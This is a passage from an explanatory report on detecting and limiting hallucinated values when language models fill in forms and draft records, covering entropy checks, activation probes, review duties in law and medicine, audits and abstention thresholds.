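High entropy means that the model's answers for the total vary, but the total on the form may still be correct. If the form shows 240, a flag at 0.90 is a false alarm. If the model wrongly writes 420 all ten times, the entropy is 0 and this self-consistent error passes the check. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next.

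Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. It reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version of entropy that treats every different wording as a different answer. The test counted all wrong answers as errors, including those a model gives consistently, which the method can't detect. The researchers therefore regard the result as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But the models answered from memory in single sentences, so the result doesn't show how well the method detects when a model has misread a document.

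For longer text, the software has to split the output into claims first. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the software computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Regenerating the whole paragraph would not work because the new version might cover different facts, such as the person's family instead of their career.

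Forms avoid much of this trouble because each field holds one value, so the software can compare values directly. They also reduce grouping mistakes. In one test, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service. A field with a fixed date format would prevent that.

### Reading a model's activations

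A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to estimate whether an output is wrong. Activations, also called hidden states, are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. Developers train the probe on outputs that people have labelled. Most probes use the activations of the model that wrote the output, so they can't be used with commercial models whose owners don't expose activations.

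Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this restriction by having a separate open model read the finished output. The model, which they call the observer, processes the source, the question and the response without writing anything. Software takes the activations from one of its middle layers, keeps only those for the tokens of the response, and averages them into a single list of numbers, h. After some rescaling and compression, the probe computes

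P(unsupported) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training on 15,090 labelled responses has set the weights w and the constant b. The source still affects the result, because the observer has already read it when it reaches the response.

Rathmayr and colleagues compared several types of detector on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a 2024 benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages. Six models wrote the responses, which were summaries, answers to questions, and texts based on structured data. About 35% of the responses contained an unsupported passage.

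| Detector | Type | AUROC | Delay per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Entailment model | 0.663 | 131 ms, on an older graphics card |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Model judge | 0.661 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | Marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | Probe | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | Probe | 0.894 | 198 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, averaged with LettuceDetect-large | Combination | 0.924 | At least 198 ms |

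Qwen2.5 3B reached 0.661 as a judge answering yes or no, while a probe on the same model's activations reached 0.879. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the probe scored higher for all four observers and conclude that the activations hold information missing from the verdict. Training could also explain the gap, because the probe had learned from 15,090 responses in the same benchmark and the judge had seen none. LettuceDetect had the same advantage over MiniCheck. In addition, MiniCheck gave one verdict on each whole response instead of checking it claim by claim. The table is therefore better evidence for training a detector on labelled examples of the task than for choosing probes over judges in general. Kovács and Recski also developed LettuceDetect, so an independent comparison would be useful.

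A trained detector can become less accurate when the task changes. Farquhar and colleagues tested a classifier that used the model's final activations and found that it performed worse when the questions came from a different dataset than its training examples. A hospital that trains a probe on discharge summaries therefore can't assume that it will work on referral letters. Changing the model that writes the text matters less for the observer design. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six models out of training, AUROC on that model's responses fell by about 0.02 at most.

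A fixed cutoff can also fail when errors are rare. Rathmayr and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. With the largest observer, F1 was 0.763 on the whole test but only about 0.40 on responses from the two models with error rates near 10%. A detector that catches 40% of errors with 40% precision would have an F1 of 0.40. Form fields may well have error rates below 10%, so a user would need to choose a new cutoff from local data and could still face many false alarms.

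### Structured data and long documents

In the part of RAGTruth closest to form filling, a model turns structured records into prose, although this is the reverse of reading a document and filling in fields. On these responses the probes scored between 0.861 and 0.880, about the same as on answers to questions. The Qwen2.5 3B judge fell to 0.421, worse than guessing. Its F1 on the whole test was low, apparently because it hardly ever answered "yes" when asked whether anything was unsupported. The judge's results are a reason to be wary of small, untrained judges, but not of the much larger models that companies can now use.

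Probes did worst on summaries, scoring between 0.770 and 0.838. The cause is unclear. The summaries had the longest sources and the shortest responses, but response length did little to predict errors in them. The design also cuts off inputs after 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. An annual report would have to be checked in pieces, and software would first have to find the piece relevant to each figure.

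Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, report tests on longer material. Their detector combines sampling with activations. It samples ten answers, takes the model's internal representation of each, and builds a matrix K that describes how these representations relate to one another. Its score is

score = det(K) + log σmax − log κ²

The determinant det(K) stands for how well the model's representations suit the task. σmax is the most that one step of text generation can magnify a small disturbance, and κ measures how unstable the representations are. Zeng and colleagues derive these terms from a theory that splits the risk of hallucination into flawed knowledge and drift during reasoning. The detector needs access to the model's activations, but it doesn't need labelled hallucinations for training.

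With a false alarm rate of 5%, HalluGuard detected between 57% and 70% of errors across five models and three benchmarks. If 50 of 1,000 fields were wrong, a detection rate of 64%, near the middle of that range, would catch 32 errors, miss 18 and raise about 48 false alarms. For long documents, Zeng and colleagues report only measures that don't depend on a cutoff. One of these, AUROC, ranged from 0.72 with GPT-2 to 0.94 with Llama 2 70B on summaries of government reports, and from 0.70 to 0.93 on questions about long stories.

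These figures need independent confirmation. For Mistral-7B on RAGTruth, the paper gives the detection rate at 5% false alarms as 69.2% in one table and 59.2% in another. For GPT-2, the two figures are 61.4% and 51.4%. The labels are also a problem. Zeng and colleagues used either word overlap with a reference answer or a model judge to decide whether an answer was wrong. With QwQ-32B on RAGTruth, AUROC was 0.85 under the overlap labels and 0.72 under the judge's. Word overlap is a poor guide on a form, where a right and a wrong answer may differ only in a number, such as 240 and 420.

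### How long the checks take

A detector's running time can understate the computation it requires. HalluGuard computes its score in less than 1 millisecond per question, but only after the model has generated ten answers. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Semantic entropy has the same overhead and also takes time to compare the answers' meanings. Rathmayr and colleagues cite an estimate that this kind of sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, which adds seconds to a live request.

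A probe doesn't require generating extra answers. In the observer design, nearly all of the delay is the 60 to 198 milliseconds the observer takes to read the text, and applying the probe's weights takes under half a millisecond. A probe on the model that wrote the output can reuse the activations from generating it.

More computation doesn't always make a detector more accurate. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors that use internal states on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The fastest took 2 milliseconds and reached an AUROC of 0.615. The most accurate took 111 milliseconds and reached 0.751, while the slowest took 3.4 seconds and reached 0.545, barely better than guessing.

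A judge model's delay depends mostly on how much it writes. The Qwen2.5 3B judge took 41 milliseconds because the software read only the probability of "yes" as its next word. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict is far slower. Artsi and colleagues put the response time of reasoning models at 5 to 10 seconds, which they consider unsuitable for high-volume tasks. That is too slow when a clerk is waiting for each record, but a company that processes invoices overnight can tolerate the delay, and the price of the extra computation matters more.

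### Checking during or after generation

Software can run a detector while the model is still writing or after the output is finished. A check during generation can stop an error before the model uses it in later steps, but it has to keep up with the model, so *PARALLAX* recommends the 2-millisecond detector for this use despite its low accuracy. Zeng and colleagues describe a problem in which someone saves $3 a day for four weeks and then buys a $12 toy. The model turned "four weeks" into 40 days, calculated 3 × 40 = 120 and answered $108 instead of $72. Catching the 40 would have prevented the wrong total and the wrong answer.

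The same thing happened over a longer stretch when a model summarized a 5,000-token policy document. The model began accurately, then merged two distant sections, then applied an exception too broadly, and after about 95 tokens introduced a rule that the document didn't contain.

A score can also guide a model as it writes. Zeng and colleagues used software that kept several partial solutions to each mathematics problem, scored them at every step and continued with the best. A model's accuracy on 500 problems rose from 72.7% with an ordinary prompt to 81.0%. When they used scores from other detectors in the same procedure, the best of these detectors reached 78.0%, so much of the gain probably came from the search procedure itself.

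Checking the finished output allows slower and more accurate methods. It also avoids judging a statement before it is complete. For example, "the patient has joint hypermobility" may continue "according to her mother, but the examination was normal". Groundedness checkers and observer probes need at least a whole claim. For a form, a sensible compromise is to check each field as soon as the model completes it, before a later field can depend on it. A final check can still stop an error if nothing leaves the system until the whole form is ready.

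### A cheap filter followed by a judge

Developers can use a slow judge less often by putting a fast detector in front of it. In 2024, the delivery company DoorDash described a deployed system that runs a filter that needs little compute, followed by a model judge. Artsi and colleagues describe a similar practice in medicine, where software sends routine requests to a compact classifier to avoid the delay of a larger model.

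If the filter catches 90% of the 50 errors in the same 1,000 fields and wrongly flags 20% of the correct fields, it would pass 45 errors and 190 correct fields to the judge, 235 in all. If the judge then catches 80% of those errors and wrongly flags 10% of those correct fields, the reviewer would get 36 errors and 19 false alarms.

| Design | Fields the judge reads | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms | Precision |
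|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Filter, then judge | 235 | 36 | 19 | 65% |

With a filter that takes 0.05 seconds and a judge that takes 5, the average time per field falls from 5 seconds to about 1.2. However, four more errors are missed, because the five that the filter lets through never reach the judge. The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. If they tend to flag the same correct fields, more than 19 false alarms will remain.

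Rathmayr and colleagues tested a related design, in which LettuceDetect scored every response and only the uncertain cases went on to a probe, whose score then replaced the original. It did worse than averaging the two scores for every response, which they attribute to the design rather than a badly chosen cutoff. The average, with a weight of 0.45 on LettuceDetect and 0.55 on the probe, produced the 0.924 in the table above. They chose these weights using the test responses, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC. Their second stage was another fast detector. With a judge that takes several seconds, averaging would require running the judge on all 1,000 fields, which the filter is meant to avoid.

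## The case for review by the people who use the output

Rules and detectors can compare an output only with material the software can reach, such as the invoice, a list of codes or the model's other answers. The people who use the output often know more. For example, a doctor who reads a draft note was in the room when the patient spoke, and will notice if the note mentions a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged, even if no document contradicts it.

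Users can also notice what is missing. A groundedness checker may find support for every statement in a note that leaves out the patient's chest pain. A doctor who remembers the chest pain can notice the omission without a list of expected contents. If the patient mentioned it before the recording started, the transcript lacks it too, and only the people present can supply it.

Supporters of user review also argue from responsibility. Someone who must answer for a result has a reason to check it and the authority to reject it, whereas a detector faces no consequences for missing an error. On this view, automatic checks can help the user, but no output should take effect until the user approves it.

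The strength of the argument depends on what the user knows. The doctor knows independently what happened in the consultation. A clerk in a central payments office may have only the invoice, and would then be repeating a comparison that software can make faster. A lawyer who asks a model for precedents has no memory of the cases and no source to compare them with, so has to look each one up.

### Professional and legal duties to review

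Courts and professional regulators are the most authoritative supporters of user review. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two High Court judges considered cases where lawyers had used, or were suspected of using, AI to write legal documents that nobody then checked. They held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it applies to those who rely on a trainee's work.

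One of the documents, a claim about emergency housing, cited a case called El Gendi. The case does not exist, but its citation number belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates. Checking only that the number existed would have missed the error, but checking that the name matched the number would have caught it. The same document also stated that a council must house an applicant during a review. The Housing Act permits this but does not require it, so catching the error requires reading the Act.

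The court's sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator and, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. The judges observed that there was "no shortage" of professional guidance on the risks, yet false citations had still reached them. They therefore called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that the court may examine in future hearings whether those leaders had done so.

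In medicine, the duty to review output mostly concerns ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, letters or billing codes. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes require careful implementation and oversight* warns that scribes may confuse positive and negative findings or record examinations that never took place. According to HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, advice from a New South Wales health regulator, there is "no safe point" at which clinicians can stop checking, and they alone are responsible for their records. Ahpra, the national regulator, takes the same position on responsibility in its *Case studies*. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI and accountability in physiotherapy* describes a tribunal member who accepted AI in principle but held that practitioners must remain "responsible and accountable for the content of a report".

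NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organizations to make sure that users review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. The organization shares responsibility with the clinician and may still be liable for harm, because it can't delegate its duty of care to the patient. The guidance describes the law on AI claims as largely uncharted. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as a risk that organizations need to reduce.

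Review also affects which products regulators examine. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that some scribes fall outside medical device rules if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Suppliers must still meet a clinical safety standard, but these products depend more on the clinician's attention.

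The European Union will require high-risk AI systems to be designed for human oversight. The text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to build these systems with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

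Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary invoice reader would normally fall outside the high-risk class.

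*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn clerks about overreliance, but the clerks' employer decides whether they must process 60 records an hour.

### What the tools ask of the user

Review is easier if the software links each value to the passage it came from. When the clerk clicks on the total of 420, the software opens the invoice at the printed total, which is 240. Users still have to read carefully, and the software should show them the surrounding text, because a link that displays only "joint hypermobility" would hide the "no" before it. PO-7719 has no passage to link to, so the missing link warns the clerk. This works only if a program locates the passages, because a model that writes its own links can invent them too.

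Side-by-side comparison puts the invoice next to the form. The clerk has to read more than with links, but can work from the invoice to the form and notice that the early-payment discount is missing. Links don't reveal this omission because the form has no entry for the discount to click on. With a scribe, the source is the transcript. NHS England suggests asking suppliers whether users can correct the transcript, and whether the summary is made of extracts or newly combined text. Newly combined text is harder to compare with the transcript because a sentence may draw on several passages.

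Highlighting uses a detector to color doubtful words so that the user can check them first. The user may then wrongly treat everything else as already checked. For instance, a detector that compares repeated answers will not color an error that appears in all of them.

A confidence label, such as "95%" or "low", leaves the user to decide how much checking each field deserves. It helps only if the labels match the actual accuracy. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring the mismatch with expected calibration error. Software groups the outputs by stated confidence and computes

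ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the group) × |actual accuracy − average stated confidence|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 fields carry a 95% confidence label and 90% of them are right, while the other 200 carry a 60% label and half are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Pesaranghader and Li present ECE as a way to catch answers that are confidently wrong. It can show that the 95% labels are too high, but not which of those 800 fields are wrong, because it is an average. A user who checks only the fields labelled 60% could find 100 errors but would miss the other 80.

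Required confirmation stops the software from saving a record until the user has approved each field. This prevents a record from going through unopened, but the user can still approve a field without checking it. A stricter design hides the model's value, has the user type the total from the invoice, and flags any difference. This takes longer, so it suits a few fields where errors are expensive.

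A button for reporting errors lets users help improve the handling of future records. A clerk who only corrects the total has fixed one payment. To report the error as well, the clerk has to stop and describe it, so the software should attach the invoice, the output and the correction automatically. Experiments are needed to measure how much any of these aids improves users' detection rates.

### Monitoring the system over time

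An edit log stores the value the model wrote, the value the user saved, and the versions of the model and prompt. It can show changes that no single reviewer would see, especially if it counts corrections separately for each field. Suppose a new model version reduces corrections to the "total" field from 60 to 24 per 1,000 records but raises corrections to the purchase-order number from 12 to 44. Corrections to order numbers have nearly quadrupled, but the combined count falls from 72 to 68, which looks like a small improvement.

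Some edits change only the wording or the format of a date, and these inflate the error count unless the software or the user labels them. A more serious problem is that the log omits any error the user misses. In the notation introduced earlier, it records only h × dc, the errors that users both detect and correct. If 500 of 10,000 fields are wrong and users correct 300 of them, the log shows an error rate of 3% when the real one is 5%. If users then become tired or more trusting and correct only 150 of 500, the log shows 1.5%. The error rate appears to have halved, but the number of errors left in the records has risen from 200 to 350.

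Random audits can reveal this. In the first case, users left 9,700 fields unchanged. An auditor compares 400 of these, chosen at random, with their sources and finds 8 errors, or 2%. At that rate, the 9,700 fields would contain about 194 errors, so users caught roughly 300 of 494, or 61%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 8 errors. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%, so users may have caught between about 44% and 76% of the errors. Auditors should also sample the edited fields, in case users replaced correct values with wrong ones.

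Auditors make mistakes too. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (Parkington, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of disagreement and error of 6 to 20% among people who screen abstracts for medical reviews. A second auditor can help with doubtful cases, but both need the original source. NHS England advises health organizations to find out how long an AI scribe keeps the audio, the transcript and the record of user actions. Once the supplier deletes the audio, an auditor can still check the note against the transcript but can't check whether the transcript is accurate. NHS England also wants organizations to collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to compare the results with the performance that suppliers report.

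Reports from users add detail that counts lack. Suppose a clerk reports that the model entered PO-7719 for an invoice with no order number. Someone first has to run the invoice again several times to see whether the error recurs, and search the log for similar cases. If the form had no way to record a missing number, the developers can allow a blank and change the prompt to say when to use it. If the model still invents numbers, they can add a rule that looks each one up in the order book. If many kinds of invoice cause trouble, they may need to retrain or replace the model. Before releasing a change, they should test it on the reported invoice and on records that the old version got right, since a prompt that encourages blanks may also make the model leave out genuine order numbers.

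Hospitals have another way to report errors that threaten patients. NHS England tells staff to report safety concerns through local incident systems, which feed a national database, and to also report medical device problems to the regulator.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Reviewing every record by hand takes a lot of time, so many designs use tiers. Automatic checks accept the easy records, correct or reject those with obvious faults, and send the uncertain ones to a person. Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, outline such a system for extracting data from loan applications and other financial documents. Its model tier looks for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that vary between attempts. Its context tier checks whether the prompt suits the document, and its data tier compares names and identifiers with databases and other sources.

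When a tier finds a likely hallucination, it applies a remedy, such as a revised prompt, and repeats the detection measures. If the problem remains, the system records it as a "residual error" and escalates the case to the next tier or to human review. For example, if an invoice's order number still varied after the system revised the prompt, a clerk would receive the invoice with a record of what the software had tried.

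A log of these cases doesn't give the residual error rate as defined here. In the first section's example, the log would include the four errors that the check flagged but correction didn't fix, and leave out the ten that the check missed. Repeating the same measures also can't show that a remedy has turned a varying wrong value into a consistent one. Pesaranghader and Li claim that their design reduces hallucinations and improves accuracy, but they report no measurements.

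Tiered review also conflicts with the duties that courts and regulators impose. A record that passes the automatic checks never reaches a person, but the Australian and English health authorities expect clinicians to review every record. Clinicians can use tiers to help decide which parts of a note deserve the most attention, but they still have to check the rest. A company that processes invoices is freer to accept some unreviewed errors in return for lower costs.

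Those costs depend on three numbers:

hours of review a day = records a day × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ 60

A company that processes 10,000 records a day, flags 6% of them and spends two minutes on each review needs 20 hours of review a day (10,000 × 0.06 × 2 ÷ 60). If each reviewer can manage six hours of concentrated checking a day, that takes four people.

| Share of records flagged | Records to review | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
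|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 600 | 20 | 4 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 40 | 7 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 333 | 56 |

These figures don't include audits. Checking a random 1% of the 9,400 unflagged records would add about three hours a day, and without this audit the company wouldn't know how many errors its automatic checks let through.

The flag rate could double without errors doubling, for example because a large supplier changes its invoice layout or a new model version makes the detector's scores less reliable. Suppose 240 of the original 600 flagged records were wrong, and all 600 extra flags are false alarms. The reviewers' work rises from 20 to 40 hours, but they still have only 240 errors to find, so each takes ten minutes of review instead of five. Precision falls from 40% to 20%, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong have less reason to look closely.

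If the company keeps only 20 hours of review a day, 600 records go unreviewed each day. After five days the backlog is 3,000 records, or 100 hours of work, and suppliers are waiting for payment. Managers could instead cut each review to one minute, which would clear the queue but probably lower the detection rate. Or they could raise the detector's cutoff until it flags 6% again, but then any errors that score just below the new cutoff would enter the accounts unreviewed.

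## The case for not letting the model write some fields

Rules, detectors and user review all check a value after a model has written it, and they usually miss some errors. Supporters of restriction would not let the model write certain fields, so it could make no errors there. Instead, a program would copy the value from a database, a person would write it, or the field would stay blank.

The argument is strongest for fields where an error is both harmful and hard to notice. A plausible but wrong dose can pass automatic checks and gives a reader no reason to question it. Kumar (2026) argues in *Beyond Logprobs* that in financial documents a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a missing one. If an order number is blank, the clerk looks it up in the order book, but a wrong number such as PO-7719 gets processed.

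Proving that checks are good enough is also difficult when the acceptable error rate is very low. Suppose a hospital would tolerate one wrong dose in 10,000. If it audited 10,000 doses and found no errors, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of meeting its limit, it would need to audit about 30,000 doses and find no errors.

Many organizations rely on a person's approval to cover the remaining risk. In a July 2026 commentary, the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk argues that this "human in the loop" does not solve the problem. The firm accepts that review is the only control that tests each claim before it does harm, but calls it the most expensive, slowest and least scalable one. A legal tool may process thousands of pages in the time a lawyer takes to read one, and full review could cancel the saving that this speed was meant to bring. A lawyer who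 asks for supporting cases also expects to find some, and is less likely to doubt an invented case that fits. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, similarly calls it a "false premise" that the person who must approve a decision can intervene.

Marks & Clerk gives no measurements. It recommends better-targeted checks, such as comparing drafts with an authoritative legal database and reserving human review for the riskiest output. Its argument supports the premise that review is not enough, but someone could accept that premise and still let the model write every field.

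### Vital signs in three Taiwanese hospitals

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further for one part of the handover document that nurses write for each patient when shifts change. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes their system, which three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University introduced in October 2024. The software fetched the patient's data from the hospital's record systems and sent it, section by section, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model since superseded, which drafted the text.

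The prompt asked for the past eight hours of vital signs, such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure, in time order. During development and testing, the model occasionally hallucinated. Chen and colleagues give the example of an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record.

Such an average could do harm even if the arithmetic were right. If a patient's readings were 36.7, 36.9 and 39.2 °C, the average would be 37.6 °C. That would pass a range check, but a nurse who read only the average would not know that the patient had just developed a high fever.

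The team first tightened the prompts, telling the model to reformat and summarize only the data it received and to add no values or inferences. It also required a nurse to review, correct and confirm each document. Even with both safeguards, the team judged the remaining risk "clinically unacceptable" for vital signs, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and had the nursing system display the recorded readings directly.

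The team still trusted the model with narrative sections, such as picking out abnormal findings from radiology and examination reports. Chen and colleagues write that it "appeared more reliable" there because it was highlighting existing text rather than generating numbers. They did not test this formally and report no error counts for either kind of section. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but the researchers did not separate error corrections from wording changes.

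Williams and colleagues found invented appointments in discharge summaries, which is a reason to doubt that narrative is safe. The Taiwanese team's dividing line is also inconsistent. Its published list of prompts still includes the one for vital signs, and it has the model extract blood glucose and laboratory values, although the argument against generating numbers applies to those too. No measured error rate supports the team's decision, which is based on its judgment of what a wrong vital sign could do to a patient.

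### Copying a value or having a person write it

Direct display suited vital signs because the nursing system already stored the readings. Software can calculate some other values, such as a patient's age. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a test of 25 summaries in German, the model had to work out the age from the dates of birth and discharge, and it got a third of the ages wrong. The researchers suggest calculating the age beforehand and including it in the data for the model. Inserting the age into the finished text would be stricter, since a model can miscopy a number.

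Copying can cause errors too. An invoice for £240 may match two open orders for drills, in which case the program should leave the order number blank. The program also has to copy from the right source. If it took the payment total from the order book, it would write £240 even when the supplier had billed £420, hiding the overcharge that the clerk is supposed to find. The total has to come from the invoice, so a model or a person has to read it.

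Some text should come only from a person. In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* bars the use of AI to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements, which should contain a person's own knowledge. The court does allow AI for chronologies, indexes and summaries of documents. The Civil Justice Council has proposed a similar rule for England and Wales. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial, but would need no declaration for other documents that name the lawyer responsible.

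Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports a fear that AI tools may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". A witness might approve a more confident version of her account without noticing the change, and there is often no document to check it against.

### Leaving a field blank when the model is unsure

Abstention is a partial version of restriction. The model still proposes a value for the field, but the software uses it only when a score suggests that it is reliable. Otherwise the field stays blank or goes to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should abstain.

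Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. The error rate among answered cases, which researchers call selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines both with simple counts. For N cases with C correct answers and E errors,

coverage = (C + E) ÷ N

error rate among answered cases = E ÷ (C + E)

To choose a threshold, people first label a sample of outputs as right or wrong. Software gives each output a confidence score, and the developer calculates both figures at several thresholds. The numbers below are invented examples for a sample of 1,000 fields.

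| Lowest score accepted | Fields answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 27 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system answers 80% of cases and the error rate among its answers falls from 5% to 2%. The 200 fields it leaves blank would have had 34 errors and 166 correct values, so the company loses about five correct values for each error it avoids. The improvement comes entirely from using the score to choose which fields to leave blank. If the system chose 200 fields at random, the other 800 would still have about 40 errors, or 5%.

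A threshold that just meets a target on the sample may miss it in use, so developers add a margin. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, describes a common method that adds one to both the number of errors and the number of answers. At a threshold of 0.8, that gives 17 ÷ 801, or 2.1%, which fails a 2% target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires an upper confidence limit on the error rate to meet the target. For 16 errors in 800 answers, the 95% upper limit is about 3%. For 6 in 600, it is just under 2%, so a developer using this test would choose 0.9 and accept 60% coverage.

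Gurram tried such methods on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct. With a target of 10% errors, the most practical method answered 31.8% of fields, and on average 9.6% of those answers were wrong. But Gurram divided the receipts in 40 different ways, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, and the error rate exceeded 10% in 19 of them. A company sets its threshold on one sample, so it could easily exceed the target.

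One cause is that errors cluster, since a model that misreads a receipt's layout gets several fields wrong together. Gurram estimates that this clustering roughly halves the information in the sample. It is also a mistake to train the score on the same fields used to set the threshold, because this makes the score look better than it is. When the score was trained this way, 12.7% of answers were wrong. A method whose guarantee treats whole receipts as the unit answered only 6% of fields on average.

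These receipts were unusually hard for the model. On a set of forms where the model got 68% of fields right, coverage under the same target was 49%. The automatic labels also marked too many correct fields as wrong. When three people checked 149 accepted receipt fields, they found only two errors. Gurram is the sole author of this offline test, and nobody has yet shown how well such a threshold works in a real office.

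The choice of score matters as much as the threshold. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model, Qwen-7B, answered 80% of a set of science questions and skipped the rest. When the skipped questions were chosen by the average probability of the model's words, 36.9% of its answers were wrong, compared with 27.1% when they were chosen by the model's check of its own answers. On a test of common misconceptions, the same change lowered the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%.

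A score based on consistency also misses self-consistent errors. Kumar's design tries to catch these with two prompts, one that asks for each field in turn and one that asks the model to list the values it finds in the document. The field-by-field prompt pushes the model to fill every field, so if only that prompt produces PO-7719, there is reason to distrust the number.

### Lost automation and human error

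Critics object that restricting the model gives up useful automation and moves the work to people, who also make mistakes. In the Taiwanese hospitals, the average time per handover document fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes. Chen and colleagues estimate that this saved 474 to 981 hours a month, although they had only one earlier month for comparison. LLRX's *It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer*, an opinion piece, argues that invented citations come from one use of the model. Lawyers can prevent nearly all of them by reading what they cite, it argues, and on this view a ban could make things worse.

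A study from a Dutch hospital supports the point about human error. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries, which clinicians rated without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them. Both versions had a median score of 5 out of 5 for correctness. The model's summaries were less complete, and both reviewers trusted 85.3% of them, compared with 95.5% of the physicians' summaries. Equal medians can hide rare but serious errors, so the result doesn't settle whether a model or a physician should write a dose.

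Human error can cancel the benefit of abstention. In the invented example, suppose a clerk fills in the 200 blanks and gets 5% wrong. That adds 10 errors to the existing 16, making 26 instead of 50. If the clerk gets 17% wrong, the error count returns to 50, and the company has paid for 200 manual entries without reducing errors. This could happen because a clerk may also misread a smudged total that the model couldn't read.

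Supporters of restriction reply that they can restrict fields one at a time, according to the harm an error would do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) takes a similar approach to measurement. It treats critical fields separately from descriptive ones and recommends reporting how many critical errors remain among the automatically accepted values. A simple rule follows from comparing costs. The model should write a value only if

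chance of an error × cost of an error < cost of getting the value another way

If typing a value by hand costs £1 and a wrong total costs £20 to put right, the model should write the total when its chance of error is below 5%. If a wrong order number costs £500, the limit is 0.2%, which would take a very large labelled sample to confirm. For the drills invoice, the result might look like this:

| Field | Source of the value | Reason |
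|---|---|---|
| Description of goods | Model | Errors are cheap and easy to see |
| Total | Model, or blank if the score is low | The amount billed appears only on the invoice |
| Purchase order | Program, from the order book, or blank if there is no single match | An invented number looks normal |
| New bank details | Person, after calling the supplier | An error could send the money to a fraudster |

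Restricting fields this way need not lose most of the time saved. Before the Taiwanese system, nurses collected data from several record systems by hand. Some of the saving probably came from fetching it automatically, and displaying the data directly keeps that part of the saving.

A model that is barred from writing a value in one field can still write it in another. The Taiwanese prompts also have the model write nursing recommendations based on the patient's data. If those data include temperatures, the model could put an invented temperature in a recommendation while the correct readings appear elsewhere on the screen. The hospital could withhold the readings from the model, but then the recommendations could not take a fever into account.

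## Can errors that a model repeats be detected and corrected?

Any field that the model still writes needs a check, but checks that compare repeated answers miss self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. How much this matters depends on how common these errors are and whether other detectors catch them.

### How often a wrong answer stays the same

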